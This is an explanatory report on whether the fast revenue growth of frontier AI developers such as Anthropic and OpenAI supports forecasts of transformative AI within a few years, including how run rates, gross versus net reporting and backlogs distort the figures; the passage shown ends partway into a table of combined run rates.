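# AI revenue growth and adoption as evidence for short timelines

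## The argument and the terms needed to judge it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability or effect on the world. Forecasters have built timelines from surveys of experts, the computing power used in training, and tests of what AI models can do. In 2025 and 2026, several of them gave more attention to the revenue of the companies that build the most capable models and to how quickly people and firms adopted their products. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), which reports on the company's amended stock-market filing. Some forecasters conclude from growth like this that AI able to transform the economy is probably only a few years away.

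In this report, transformative AI means AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Short timelines are the view that such AI is likely within a few years, roughly by the early 2030s. Many forecasters instead predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, and not all of them define it the same way. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the term in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) to mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A forecast date for AGI may not be the date for transformative AI, because an AI could meet that definition some years before its effects appeared in the economy, and an AI that fell short in a few respects might still transform the economy.

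A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general models. Here the term mainly means OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic. Google also trains frontier models, but it earns most of its money from other things. In *An update on AI’s most important number*, a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) found no company besides OpenAI and Anthropic that does little other than develop models and has sales of at least $1 billion a year.

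### The premises

People who find the argument persuasive put it in different ways, but most versions come down to four steps:

1. Customers pay frontier developers because the models do useful work for them.
2. These payments are growing several-fold a year.
3. If they go on growing like that, they will soon reach a scale that only transformative AI could earn.
4. So transformative AI is probably near.

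The first step is a modest claim about the present. Subscribers who get nothing from a chatbot can cancel, and Schubert (2026) points out in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* that talk of hype is a stronger objection to company valuations and investments than to spending on a tool people use every day. The growth rate of these payments is documented, though the records take some sorting out. Only step 3 makes forecasts. It claims both that growth will continue and that only transformative AI could earn the revenue this growth would eventually reach.

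Anthropic warns investors in its filing that its current pace of growth may not last as the market matures, and that customers could spend less or move to cheaper or open-source models, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). Companies that sell shares to the public routinely include such warnings, so this one is weak evidence of a slowdown.

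The claim that only transformative AI could earn revenue above some level rests on the breadth of work that revenue would require. Anthropic estimates in the same filing that knowledge workers accounted for more than $40 trillion of global economic value in 2025. To collect several trillion dollars a year, a developer would have to sell useful work to nearly every industry that employs such people, and its revenue would presumably stop growing well before that if its model had a serious gap in its abilities. The argument depends as much on how quickly the revenue arrives as on its size. Given a decade or two, models not much better than today's might spread into enough offices and products to earn similar sums. If the same revenue arrived within three years, much better models would be a likelier explanation than the slow spread of models like today's.

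The argument also risks being circular. If only transformative AI could earn the forecast revenue, then forecasting that revenue already assumes transformative AI, and anyone who doubts the AI will doubt the revenue for the same reasons. The revenue curve adds evidence only if there is a reason to expect it to continue that doesn't assume the conclusion. One such reason would be several years in which growth did not slow at sizes where other companies' growth did.

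### Usefulness, dates and funding

Discussions of AI revenue often treat three independent claims as one: that revenue shows AI is useful now, that its trend can be used to predict when transformative AI will arrive, and that it funds the computing power needed for further progress. Customers pay almost ten billion dollars a month for Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, according to an estimate by You and Bye. This is good evidence that many customers find the models useful, regardless of how revenue changes next year.

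The claim about funding is that revenue helps cause progress. Computing power (compute) is a frontier developer's largest expense. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Better models bring in more revenue, which developers use to buy more compute and build better models. This loop could run even if revenue were no guide to how close transformative AI is, since developers can also buy chips with investors' money. The following sections test whether revenue shows that AI is useful now and whether the revenue trend can be used to predict when transformative AI will arrive. They discuss the funding of compute only where it is relevant to growth.

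### Exponential growth and diffusion

Revenue grows exponentially when it rises by the same multiple every year. That multiple, called the growth factor, is one year's revenue divided by the previous year's. If revenue triples, the growth factor is 3, or 3x. News reports usually give growth as a percentage, which counts only the increase, so tripling is growth of 200%. Anthropic's half-year revenue rose by "nearly 1,300 per cent" in 2026, which is a growth factor of nearly 14.

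A business that starts with 1 unit of revenue develops as follows at three different growth factors:

| Year | 1.5x a year | 3x a year | 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 9 | 100 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 27 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 81 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 243 | 100,000 |

Revenue growth of 1.5x a year would be very good for almost any large company, but after five years it produces less than a thirtieth of the revenue that 3x does. Revenue takes about 17 years to grow a thousandfold at 1.5x, a little over six at 3x, and three at 10x. At 3x, two thirds of each year's revenue is new that year, so a forecaster who misjudges the end of that growth by one year gets the final revenue wrong by a factor of three.

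These properties explain why revenue extrapolations give such near dates, and why those dates depend so heavily on the growth rate. If frontier AI's revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the present world economy in about six years. You and Bye make this calculation "very naively" and do not treat it as a reasonable forecast. A tenfold higher target would add only about two years at that pace, but slower growth would delay the date much more. The same newsletter describes how growth ordinarily slows as an industry matures, from 3x a year to 2x, then to 1.5x, then to 1.2x or 1.3x. A business on that path, growing 1.25x in the fourth and fifth years, would end at about 14 units, compared with 243 for the business in the table. Both would have had 3 units after the first year.

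Whether growth slows depends partly on where it comes from. Diffusion is the spread of an existing capability to more users and uses, such as when an accountancy firm buys Claude for a second department. It is distinct from progress, which is when a new model can do work that no earlier model could. If all progress stopped tomorrow, revenue would very likely keep rising for a while, because many potential customers have not yet adopted what exists. But diffusion usually runs out within some years, as fewer new customers and uses remain. The launch of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 set off a burst of diffusion. OpenAI's revenue rose more than tenfold, to a rate of $1 billion a year in 2023, and then growth slowed to a tripling in 2024. Coding agents, which are programs that write and test software with little supervision, set off another burst around the end of 2025. It is unclear whether each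 new level of capability will start its own wave of diffusion or the market as a whole will become saturated.

### How developers earn money

The routes by which money reaches a frontier developer differ in how closely a payment follows the work that a model does.

Subscriptions are the most familiar source of AI revenue. A person or employer pays a fixed monthly fee for an application such as ChatGPT. In late 2024, OpenAI said most of its revenue came from subscriptions, according to Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business* (2025). Someone who asks one question a week may pay the same fee as a daily user, so subscription revenue depends on the number of subscribers and the price, and is only loosely related to how much work the application does.

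Other customers pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or image that a model reads or writes. In English text, a token is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Software companies typically connect their products to a model through an application programming interface (API), and the developer charges them for every token that passes through. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports, from the company's then-confidential filing, that Anthropic earned about $3.8 billion from customers who paid by use in 2025 and $789 million from subscriptions. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), a profile of Anthropic's chief executive, infers that a company that sells the model itself, rather than an application around it, is a barometer of AI's progress. The inference is reasonable, but revenue can overstate progress,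 because an agent that needs ten attempts at a task uses more tokens, and so brings in more money, than one that needs two. Revenue can also understate progress, because a developer that halves its price can do twice the work for the same revenue.

Many of these sales go through cloud companies, which rent out computing power and software over the internet. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their cloud customers, bill them, keep a fee and pass on the rest. Such sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Reuters calculated that the fee was about 16 cents on the dollar in 2025. The customer gets the same model as in a direct sale, but companies can account for the fee differently, which complicates comparisons between developers.

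AI companies can also earn revenue from advertising, where other companies pay for users' attention and the users may pay nothing. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* observed that Anthropic is not building an advertising network. Advertising revenue would be weaker evidence for short timelines than other revenue, because it would show that many people spend time with a product, as they do with television, but not how much they would pay for the model's work.

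### Why proponents prefer revenue, and the first doubt

Researchers usually measure AI progress with benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks used to score models. Benchmarks have two drawbacks that revenue avoids. First, developers can train a model for the kinds of questions a benchmark contains, so its score may rise faster than its general usefulness. It is harder to get thousands of firms to keep paying for something that does not help them. Second, no one knows what benchmark score would mark the arrival of transformative AI. Revenue is measured in dollars, as is the economy that such AI would transform, so a forecaster can at least say what share of the economy AI has reached.

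Schubert makes the case by comparing revenue with older methods of forecasting AI. The 2020 Bio Anchors report, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, compared projected computing power with estimates of what the human brain uses. It gave a median date around 2052, but it depended on a contestable analogy between brains and machines, and choosing a different analogy shifted the date by decades. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, instead measures the length of task that a model can complete. This is more direct, though METR's tasks are tidier than most real jobs. Schubert argues that payments from customers require the least theory of all, and that those who expect very long timelines must explain why the growth should slow dramatically.

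The AI Futures Project uses revenue as one of three forecasting methods but gives most weight to another, coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. The group is forecasting the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose the use of AI for coding. It finds it easier to estimate the uplift that corresponds to this milestone than the revenue. The advantage of a common unit therefore depends on what is being forecast. Dollars give a natural threshold for when AI will make up a large share of the economy, but a much vaguer one for when AI can take over a particular kind of work.

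Sceptics first object that many technologies have earned fortunes without transforming everything. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, agrees that revenue is probably the most reliable trend to extrapolate, but still gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work. One of his reasons is that the revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion a year, and then growth slowed tenfold after the dotcom boom. Adjusted for inflation, revenue doubled at most twice more in the following quarter-century. Someone who extrapolated the 1990s trend in 2000 would have predicted that internet companies would absorb the world economy within about a decade. A single firm can also grow very large on a narrow product. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* gives the example of ByteDance,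 TikTok's owner, whose annual revenue grew from $10 billion to $100 billion between 2019 and 2024, mostly from short videos and the advertisements shown among them. Even the AI Futures Project, whose members mostly expect short timelines, concedes in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that every earlier fast-growing technology sector has eventually levelled off.

Yarrow Bouchard went further in a reply to Schubert, arguing that AI useful only for certain tasks could earn a great deal, and that a trend means little without an account of what causes it and why the cause will persist. Josh You answered in the same discussion that Anthropic's growth in 2026 had already ruled out the view that large language models are merely the next internet or smartphone, industries whose leaders take in about $1 trillion a year. He added that this did not prove transformative AI to be imminent, though he found it strongly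 suggestive. Ruling out that view is far from showing that transformative AI is imminent. In a world economy of more than $100 trillion, an AI industry three times the size he gives for smartphones would have revenue equal to about 3% of output, which could still leave most of the economy running much as before.

To judge the argument, a reader has to answer several questions in order, and an error in an early answer carries over into the rest. The first is what a reported revenue figure counts and over what period. Once the figures are comparable, the reader can ask how fast revenue has grown, what date that growth implies, and how much that date changes with the threshold and the growth factor. The next questions are whether revenue rises because models improve or because existing ones spread, whether it can keep compounding at several times its present size, and how accurate earlier forecasts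 of AI revenue have been. The reader also needs to know how much value customers get for their money, how many people and firms use AI and how heavily, and whether the firms that use it produce more. The last question is how far all this should shift an estimate of timelines that also rests on other evidence.

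## How to read a reported AI revenue figure

Two news stories published in the same month can give revenue figures for the same AI company that differ by a factor of two, and both can be correct. A reader can explain most of these differences by checking who gave each figure, whether it comes from audited accounts or a leak, what period's revenue was scaled up to get it, whether it is gross or net of partners' fees, and whether the company has earned the money or only signed a contract for it.

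### Who gave the figure

The best source on Anthropic is its prospectus, the S-1 form that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. Anthropic published it on October 26, 2026, added third-quarter results on November 2, and updated it again the following week. Investors can sue a company over false statements in a prospectus, which gives it a strong reason to get the figures right. However, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice on its cover that no regulator has judged its accuracy.

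Until then, outsiders relied mostly on the company's announcements. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that Anthropic regularly gave its run rate when it announced new funding: about $9 billion at the end of 2025, more than $30 billion in April 2026 and $47 billion in May. A company chooses when to make such announcements and is presumably more likely to make them after a good month, so a series built from them may leave out slow periods.

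Journalists' unnamed sources have a mixed record. One gave Reuters Breakingviews the formula behind Anthropic's run rate, which Willison quoted in May 2026 and the prospectus later confirmed. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter discussed a reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion before the company filed its official figure of $16.96 billion. Unnamed sources also supplied the figure of almost $70 billion for OpenAI that Axios had to correct nine days later because of a problem with what it counted.

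### The period behind a run rate

A run rate is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year. The simplest version multiplies the latest month by 12, so a company that took in $500 million in June has a run rate of $6 billion. Anthropic's definition, which National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* takes from the prospectus, treats its two main kinds of revenue separately:

Run rate = 13 × (usage fees over the last 28 days) + 12 × (one month's subscription fees)

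If customers paid $400 million for usage in the last 28 days and $50 million for a month's subscriptions, the run rate would be $5.2 billion ($400 million × 13) plus $0.6 billion ($50 million × 12), or $5.8 billion. A 28-day window always contains the same number of weekends, and its fixed length prevents longer months from inflating the usage figure.

Many reports call the same quantity annual recurring revenue, or ARR. The name suits software sold on yearly contracts, but it overstates how certain future revenue is for a business that mostly charges by use. A run rate is based on the last four weeks, and customers haven't necessarily committed to spending at that rate for the next 48. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that five customers accounted for roughly 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers could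 cut their spending at any time.

Recognized revenue is the amount a company records for a period under accounting rules, based on the service it delivered in that period. If a customer pays $1,200 on October 1 for a year's subscription, the seller recognizes $100 a month, so it records $300 for that calendar year. The same subscription adds $1,200 to the run rate from its first month.

In a growing company the run rate always exceeds the past year's revenue, because the year includes earlier months when sales were smaller. The size of the gap follows from the growth factor. Suppose the run rate is now R and has grown steadily by a factor of g over the past year. Then s years ago (with s between 0 and 1) it was R × g^(−s). Adding up revenue at all those rates, which means integrating from s = 0 to s = 1, gives the past year's revenue:

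Past year's revenue = R × (1 − 1/g) / ln g

Dividing R by this gives the ratio of run rate to revenue:

Run rate / past year's revenue = ln g / (1 − 1/g)

The ratio of run rate to annual revenue is about 1.2 when revenue grows 1.5x a year, 1.6 at 3x, 2.0 at 5x and 2.6 at 10x. At 10x, almost half of the year's revenue arrives in its last three months. A company growing that fast can therefore accurately report a run rate of $26 billion and annual revenue of $10 billion on the same day.

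In practice the ratio is slightly lower, because sales from a 28-day window are two weeks old on average and a fast-growing company has grown since. This lag lowers the run rate by about 4% when revenue is growing 3x a year and about 8% when it is growing 10x a year.

### Gross and net reporting

When a customer buys a model through a cloud company, the developer can count the customer's full payment as revenue (gross reporting) or only the part that it receives (net reporting). Suppose that the customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $16, the average cut that Reuters calculated for Anthropic's partners in 2025. Anthropic reports such sales gross, while OpenAI reports certain partner sales net. With the same fee in both cases, the sale would go into their accounts as follows:

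| | Gross (Anthropic) | Net (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Partner's fee, entered as an expense | $16 | none |
| Left for the developer's other costs | $84 | $84 |

The developer ends up with the same money either way. Under accounting rules, the choice depends on whether the seller is the principal in the sale or an agent for someone else. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, explains in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that the test is mainly who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product. She says two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions. Reuters found in the confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus that the company considers itself the principal because it sets the prices and delivers the service. Anthropic records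 the partners' cut as a marketing cost. OpenAI has told investors and employees that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars.

The largest error in the recent record came from using a revenue figure calculated by one method in a discussion that used another. On September 29, 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. On October 8, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. The higher figure included money that OpenAI's partners keep, because it came from information OpenAI had shared with investors who wanted a number comparable to Anthropic's. Both companies' methods comply with US accounting rules.

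The $20 billion correction is oddly large, though. If OpenAI's partners had kept 16 cents of each dollar, as Anthropic's did, they would have needed $125 billion a year in sales to account for it. OpenAI's share of those sales would be $105 billion, twice its total revenue. So either OpenAI's partners keep a much larger part of what they sell, or the investors' figure included something more than partner fees. If, for example, OpenAI received only 20 cents of each dollar, $25 billion of partner sales would account for the difference. The fee in the table therefore illustrates the method but is not a good estimate of the fees in OpenAI's contracts.

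The effect of converting Anthropic's figures to the net method is also uncertain. A person familiar with its finances told Axios that the change would lower its revenue by 6 to 10%. That fits 2025, when partner fees were $351 million, just under 8% of revenue. But Hindustan Times reports that fees to channel partners, a group that includes the cloud companies, were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. That increase alone is about 17% of revenue for the half-year. Some of it may have gone to partners whose fees would count as an expense under either method, so 17% is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

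Anthropic's run rate at the end of September 2026 was $71 billion on its own method, which is gross. Deducting 6 to 17% lowers that to between $59 billion and $67 billion, compared with OpenAI's $50 billion. On the gross method, OpenAI was almost level with Anthropic, at nearly $70 billion. Anthropic led in both comparisons, but a claim about the size of its lead means little unless it comes with the method used.

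Gross revenue is more relevant to judging how useful the models are, because it is closer to what customers are willing to pay for the models' work. Net revenue is closer to what the developer can spend on compute, so it is more relevant to the claim that revenue funds further progress.

### Checking run rates against accounts

Accounting rules do not define a run rate, so each company decides how to calculate its own. The annual accounts in a US prospectus must be audited, but the quarterly accounts since then usually do not have to be. Readers can therefore trust Anthropic's 2025 revenue a little more than its 2026 figures, and both more than a run rate in a press release. They can also now use the accounts to check whether the company's earlier claims were honest.

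Anthropic's run rate grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to about $9 billion at the end. If it had grown at a constant percentage rate, the year's revenue would have been (9 − 1) / ln 9, or about $3.6 billion. The company reports $4.59 billion, about a quarter more. If it had inflated its run rate, one would expect reported revenue to be below the estimate, so the gap needs another explanation.

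Growth was not smooth. Silicon UK reported run rates of $2 billion around the end of March and $3 billion at the end of May, and the company announced more than $5 billion for August, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Valued at $183 Billion Amid ‘Exponential Growth in Demand’*. Growth was faster early in the year, so the company spent more months at the higher levels. The timing of the window matters too. If Anthropic already used its present formula, a run rate for the end of August mostly describes sales made during August, when the company was smaller than on the month's last day. These two corrections close most of the gap:

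| Way of estimating 2025 revenue | Result |
|---|---|
| Smooth growth from $1 billion to $9 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Growth through the figures for March, May and August | $4.0 billion |
| The same figures, each treated as the sales of the month just ended | $4.4 billion |
| Revenue in the accounts | $4.59 billion |

Rounding could explain the remaining 5%, since the company gave some of these figures as "over" or "approximately" a round number.

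The same check works for the third quarter of 2026, when revenue was $16.96 billion according to Financial Express. NDTV Profit and The Business Times' *Anthropic’s potential record IPO draws orders for six times the shares available* together report run rates of $65 billion at the end of July and $71 billion on September 30. If the August run rate was halfway between, at $68 billion, the three months add up to 65/12 + 68/12 + 71/12, or $17.0 billion. This is within 1% of the reported revenue, though the August value is a guess.

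Some press reports in September 2026 put Anthropic's run rate at $100 billion, but the company's accounts show that sales were lower than that at the time. A $100 billion run rate means $8.3 billion a month. If September had brought in that much, and July and August $5.4 billion each, as a $65 billion run rate implies, the quarter's revenue would have been about $19 billion, more than $2 billion above what the company reported. Gross versus net reporting cannot explain the difference, because Anthropic's figures were already gross. Even on October 31, its run rate was $81 billion. The $100 billion may have been a projection that other outlets repeated without its date.

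The ratio of run rate to past revenue can also show whether growth has been steady. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives revenue of $2.545 billion for the first nine months of 2025, which leaves $2.05 billion for the last quarter of that year. Adding the $33.24 billion from the next nine months gives about $35.3 billion for the 12 months to September 2026. The run rate on September 30 was twice that, which would fit steady growth of 5x a year. But revenue for those 12 months was about 13 times that of the previous 12. Steady growth of 13x a year would give a ratio of 2.8, or about 2.5 after allowing for the 28-day window. The lower actual ratio is a sign that growth had slowed by the end of the period.

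Even a careful reader can make a mistake when one document reports both revenue and a run rate. National Law Review warned that Anthropic would present accounts up to September 30 next to a run rate for October 31. Dividing the $81 billion October run rate by the $35.3 billion of revenue gives 2.3, which would hide part of the slowdown because the run rate is dated a month after the accounts end.

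No such test is possible for OpenAI yet. It has filed for a stock-market listing only confidentially, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, so outsiders have neither its accounts nor its definition of a run rate. Anthropic's claims held up, which is mild evidence that AI companies generally report their run rates honestly, but it does not verify OpenAI's.

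### Bookings and backlog

The largest numbers in AI news usually describe contracts. Bookings are the value of contracts that a company signs in a period. Backlog is the contracted revenue that it has not yet earned, and it changes as follows:

Closing backlog = opening backlog + bookings − revenue recognized from those contracts − cancellations

A customer who prepays $1,200 for a one-year subscription on October 1 adds $1,200 to that quarter's bookings. By December 31, the seller has recognized $300 as revenue, and the remaining $900 is backlog. The $900 is also deferred revenue, which is money a company has billed or collected for a service it has yet to deliver. If the customer had agreed to pay monthly instead, the backlog would still be $900, but the deferred revenue would be zero. Sean (2026), in *Cloud Commitment vs Deferred Revenue*, warns against confusing deferred revenue with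 a commitment to buy later that the supplier has not yet invoiced.

A frontier developer's promises to buy computing power become backlog at its suppliers. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services through April 2036 and must pay the difference if it uses less, as Mint's *Explained* describes. Amazon can count on the money from the day of signing but cannot yet recognize it as revenue. It bills Anthropic as it supplies the computing power over about ten years, moving an average of $11 billion a year from backlog to revenue. Including minimums owed to Google and Microsoft, Anthropic has committed at least $276.2 billion to the three cloud companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) describes this as a firm minimum for their backlogs and stresses that the money comes in only as they deliver the capacity.

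Anthropic's commitments to all suppliers total $900.9 billion, but this figure does not measure the AI market. Only $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, according to NDTV Profit, and about half of the total is due by the end of 2030. Some of the contracts are also less binding than others. Muppidi and Hirsch point out that, from 2027, Anthropic can leave a deal to rent computing power from SpaceX with 90 days' notice.

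A forecaster who cites cloud companies' growing backlogs as separate evidence that AI revenue will keep rising is partly counting the same forecast twice. Anthropic signs cloud contracts because it expects demand for Claude to grow, and those contracts then count toward its suppliers' backlogs. The contracts show that Anthropic is willing to risk a great deal on its forecast, but they add no new information about whether demand will grow.

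Adding up revenue from companies at different levels of the industry causes a similar error. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through Amazon. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and Amazon records a fee of $16. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 55 cents on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, so its suppliers would record another $55. The three amounts add up to $171 of "AI revenue", although the customer spent only $100.

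### Investors who are also customers or suppliers

Several of Anthropic's suppliers own part of it. Google has invested about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times, and has promised a further $20 billion if the company meets certain targets. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* reports that Anthropic was raising another $26 billion by selling shares privately alongside its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026. The buyers include Google and the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

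Critics call such arrangements circular. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer and the developer spends it on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales although no outside customer has bought anything. The chips are real and the investment may be sensible, but these sales show only that the chipmaker was willing to risk money on the developer.

When a supplier invests in an AI developer that then buys from it, the arrangement inflates the supplier's revenue. It does not directly inflate the developer's revenue, because the developer records the investment as capital. The argument for short timelines rests mostly on what Anthropic and OpenAI earn from their customers, and that revenue is therefore less open to this criticism than cloud and chip sales are. It would be inflated if investors bought the developer's products to make their investment look better.

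PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, warns that Anthropic's two largest shareholders, Amazon and Google, are also the companies it receives the most revenue from or through. This is a serious commercial risk, since either could favour its own models. It is weaker evidence of artificial demand, because most of these sales appear to be to other firms that chose Claude and pay for it through Amazon or Google. Amazon and Google also buy Claude for their own use, but outsiders cannot tell how much because Anthropic does not name its largest customers. Even if its five largest customers were all investors, about three quarters of its revenue would come from other customers.

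Some revenue may also be doubtful, even though it meets any accounting standard, because the company could lose it by enforcing its own rules. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The article suggests that these customers probably include other AI labs training models on Claude's answers.

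### Errors in level and errors in growth

Most of these mistakes affect a forecast less than their size suggests, provided they stay the same over time. If every figure in a series is 40% too high, the growth factor is still correct. The forecast reaches any threshold too early by ln 1.4 / ln g years, where g is the annual growth factor. That is less than four months if revenue triples each year. Using $70 billion for OpenAI instead of $50 billion, with the whole series on the same gross method, would cause an error of that size. Consistently using run rates instead of annual revenue is just as harmless while growth is steady.

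Changing the method partway through a series distorts the growth rate much more. The September report put OpenAI's growth since the start of the third quarter at more than 70%, which implies a starting point of about $41 billion. That is close to the $40 billion OpenAI gave in August using its usual method. If the starting point was net and the end point gross, most of the apparent growth came from the change of method, and net revenue grew only from $41 billion to $50 billion, or about 22%. Over a year, growth of 70% a quarter would multiply revenue by more than eight, while 22% a quarter would multiply it by a little over two.

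Comparing a year's revenue with a later run rate has the same effect. Anthropic's October 2026 run rate of $81 billion is almost 18 times its 2025 revenue. The proper comparison is between run rates, and the October figure is nine times the one from the end of 2025, ten months earlier.

Even if the accounting method stays the same, gross reporting can also raise the reported growth rate when partners' fees take a rising share of sales. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it was a year earlier. Subtracting partner fees from both periods would lower the multiple only to about 12 or 13.

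Growth rates calculated from short-window run rates are volatile even when the definition of run rate stays the same. Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion to $71 billion in the two months to September 30, an annual pace of 1.7x, and then to $81 billion in October alone, an annual pace of almost 5x. Over all three months, the annual pace was about 2.4x. A product launch, a holiday or one large customer can move a 28-day figure by several percent, and annualizing one month's growth compounds that change twelve times. Growth factors calculated from recognized revenue over several quarters are steadier but slower to reflect a change.

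## Putting together the revenue record

Recognized revenue is the most reliable part of the record. In the table below, "audited" figures come from the annual accounts in Anthropic's prospectus. "Company-stated" figures are unaudited figures that a company published, including Anthropic's 2026 quarters. "Leaked" figures reached the press through documents or unnamed people.

| Period | Anthropic | Status | OpenAI | Status |
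|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | audited | about $1 billion | leaked |
| 2024 | $386 million | audited | $3.7 billion | leaked |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | audited | over $13 billion | company-stated forecast |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | company-stated | $5.7 billion | leaked |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | company-stated | $6.7 billion | leaked |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | company-stated | $10 billion | leaked |
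| First nine months of 2026 | $33.24 billion | company-stated | $22.4 billion | sum of leaked figures |

Financial Express took Anthropic's yearly figures from the company's prospectus, and Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, gives the quarterly figures. OpenAI's early figures are rougher. Epoch AI collected press reports for 2023, and Silicon UK gave the 2024 figure. The only figure for 2025 is a forecast by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who expected "well more" than $13 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Trillion-Dollar Questions Bubble to the Top for OpenAI*. The figures for the first two quarters of 2026 come from Jin and Driebusch's *OpenAI's second-quarter sales show tepid growth compared with Anthropic*, and the third from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. OpenAI gave these quarterly figures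 to its investors, which lends them some credibility, but outsiders cannot check them against accounts.

### Quarterly growth in 2026

Anthropic's revenue grew 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then 47% from the second to the third. If it kept growing 47% a quarter, it would still multiply by about 4.6 in a year. The second quarter's growth rate, which was unlikely to last, would have multiplied it by almost 36.

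The company's 2025 quarters put this slowdown in perspective. Fortune, carrying a Bloomberg report on leaked documents, gives $787 million for the second quarter of 2025. Subtracting from the half-year, nine-month and annual totals gives the other quarters:

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.4 billion | |
| Q2 2025 | $0.8 billion | about 110% |
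| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | 47% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Growth also slowed to 47% at the end of 2025, then almost tripled within three months. So one slow quarter in 2026 is weak evidence that Anthropic's fastest growth is over, although the company was about eight times larger by then. Possible explanations for the 2026 slowdown include stronger rivals and a summer lull, both of which Zvi mentions in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

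OpenAI's growth, by contrast, rose from 18% in the second quarter to 49% in the third. That quarter, the two companies grew at nearly the same rate, and their combined revenue rose from $18.3 billion to $27.0 billion.

OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion suggests that the growth rate reported in September was about right, even though the headline figure was on a different basis from OpenAI's usual one. CNA's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70 billion, Axios reports* said the run rate had grown more than 70% since the start of July. If the run rate was already $41 billion at the start of July, most of that growth could have come from the switch to a gross figure. But a steady rise from $41 billion to $50 billion would have brought in more than $11 billion over the quarter. Revenue of $10 billion fits better with a rise from about $30 billion to $50 billion, or 67%. That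 starting point is also consistent with Evans (2026), a technology analyst who wrote that OpenAI had apparently just passed $30 billion around the end of May.

OpenAI's growth then stopped, at least for a while. A December 2026 Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times, puts the company's annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. OpenAI's measure combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, much like Anthropic's formula. Quarterly revenue will take longer to reflect this. Even if the run rate stays at $50 billion through December, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter. The first quarter of 2027 would be the first with no growth.

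Anthropic's run rate rose 14% in October, to $81 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Even at that pace, revenue could grow by a smaller percentage in the fourth quarter than in the third. If the run rate kept rising 14% a month, it would pass $105 billion by the end of December, and fourth-quarter revenue would be about $23 billion, up 37% from the third quarter. Anthropic would need almost $25 billion to match the third quarter's 47% growth.

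### The combined run rate

A customer who switches from ChatGPT to Claude adds to Anthropic's growth without adding to the industry's. You and Bye therefore combine the two companies' run rates. The first four totals in this table are theirs, and the last two extend the series using later reports.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $0.09 billion (leaked) | $2 billion (leaked) | $2.1 billion |
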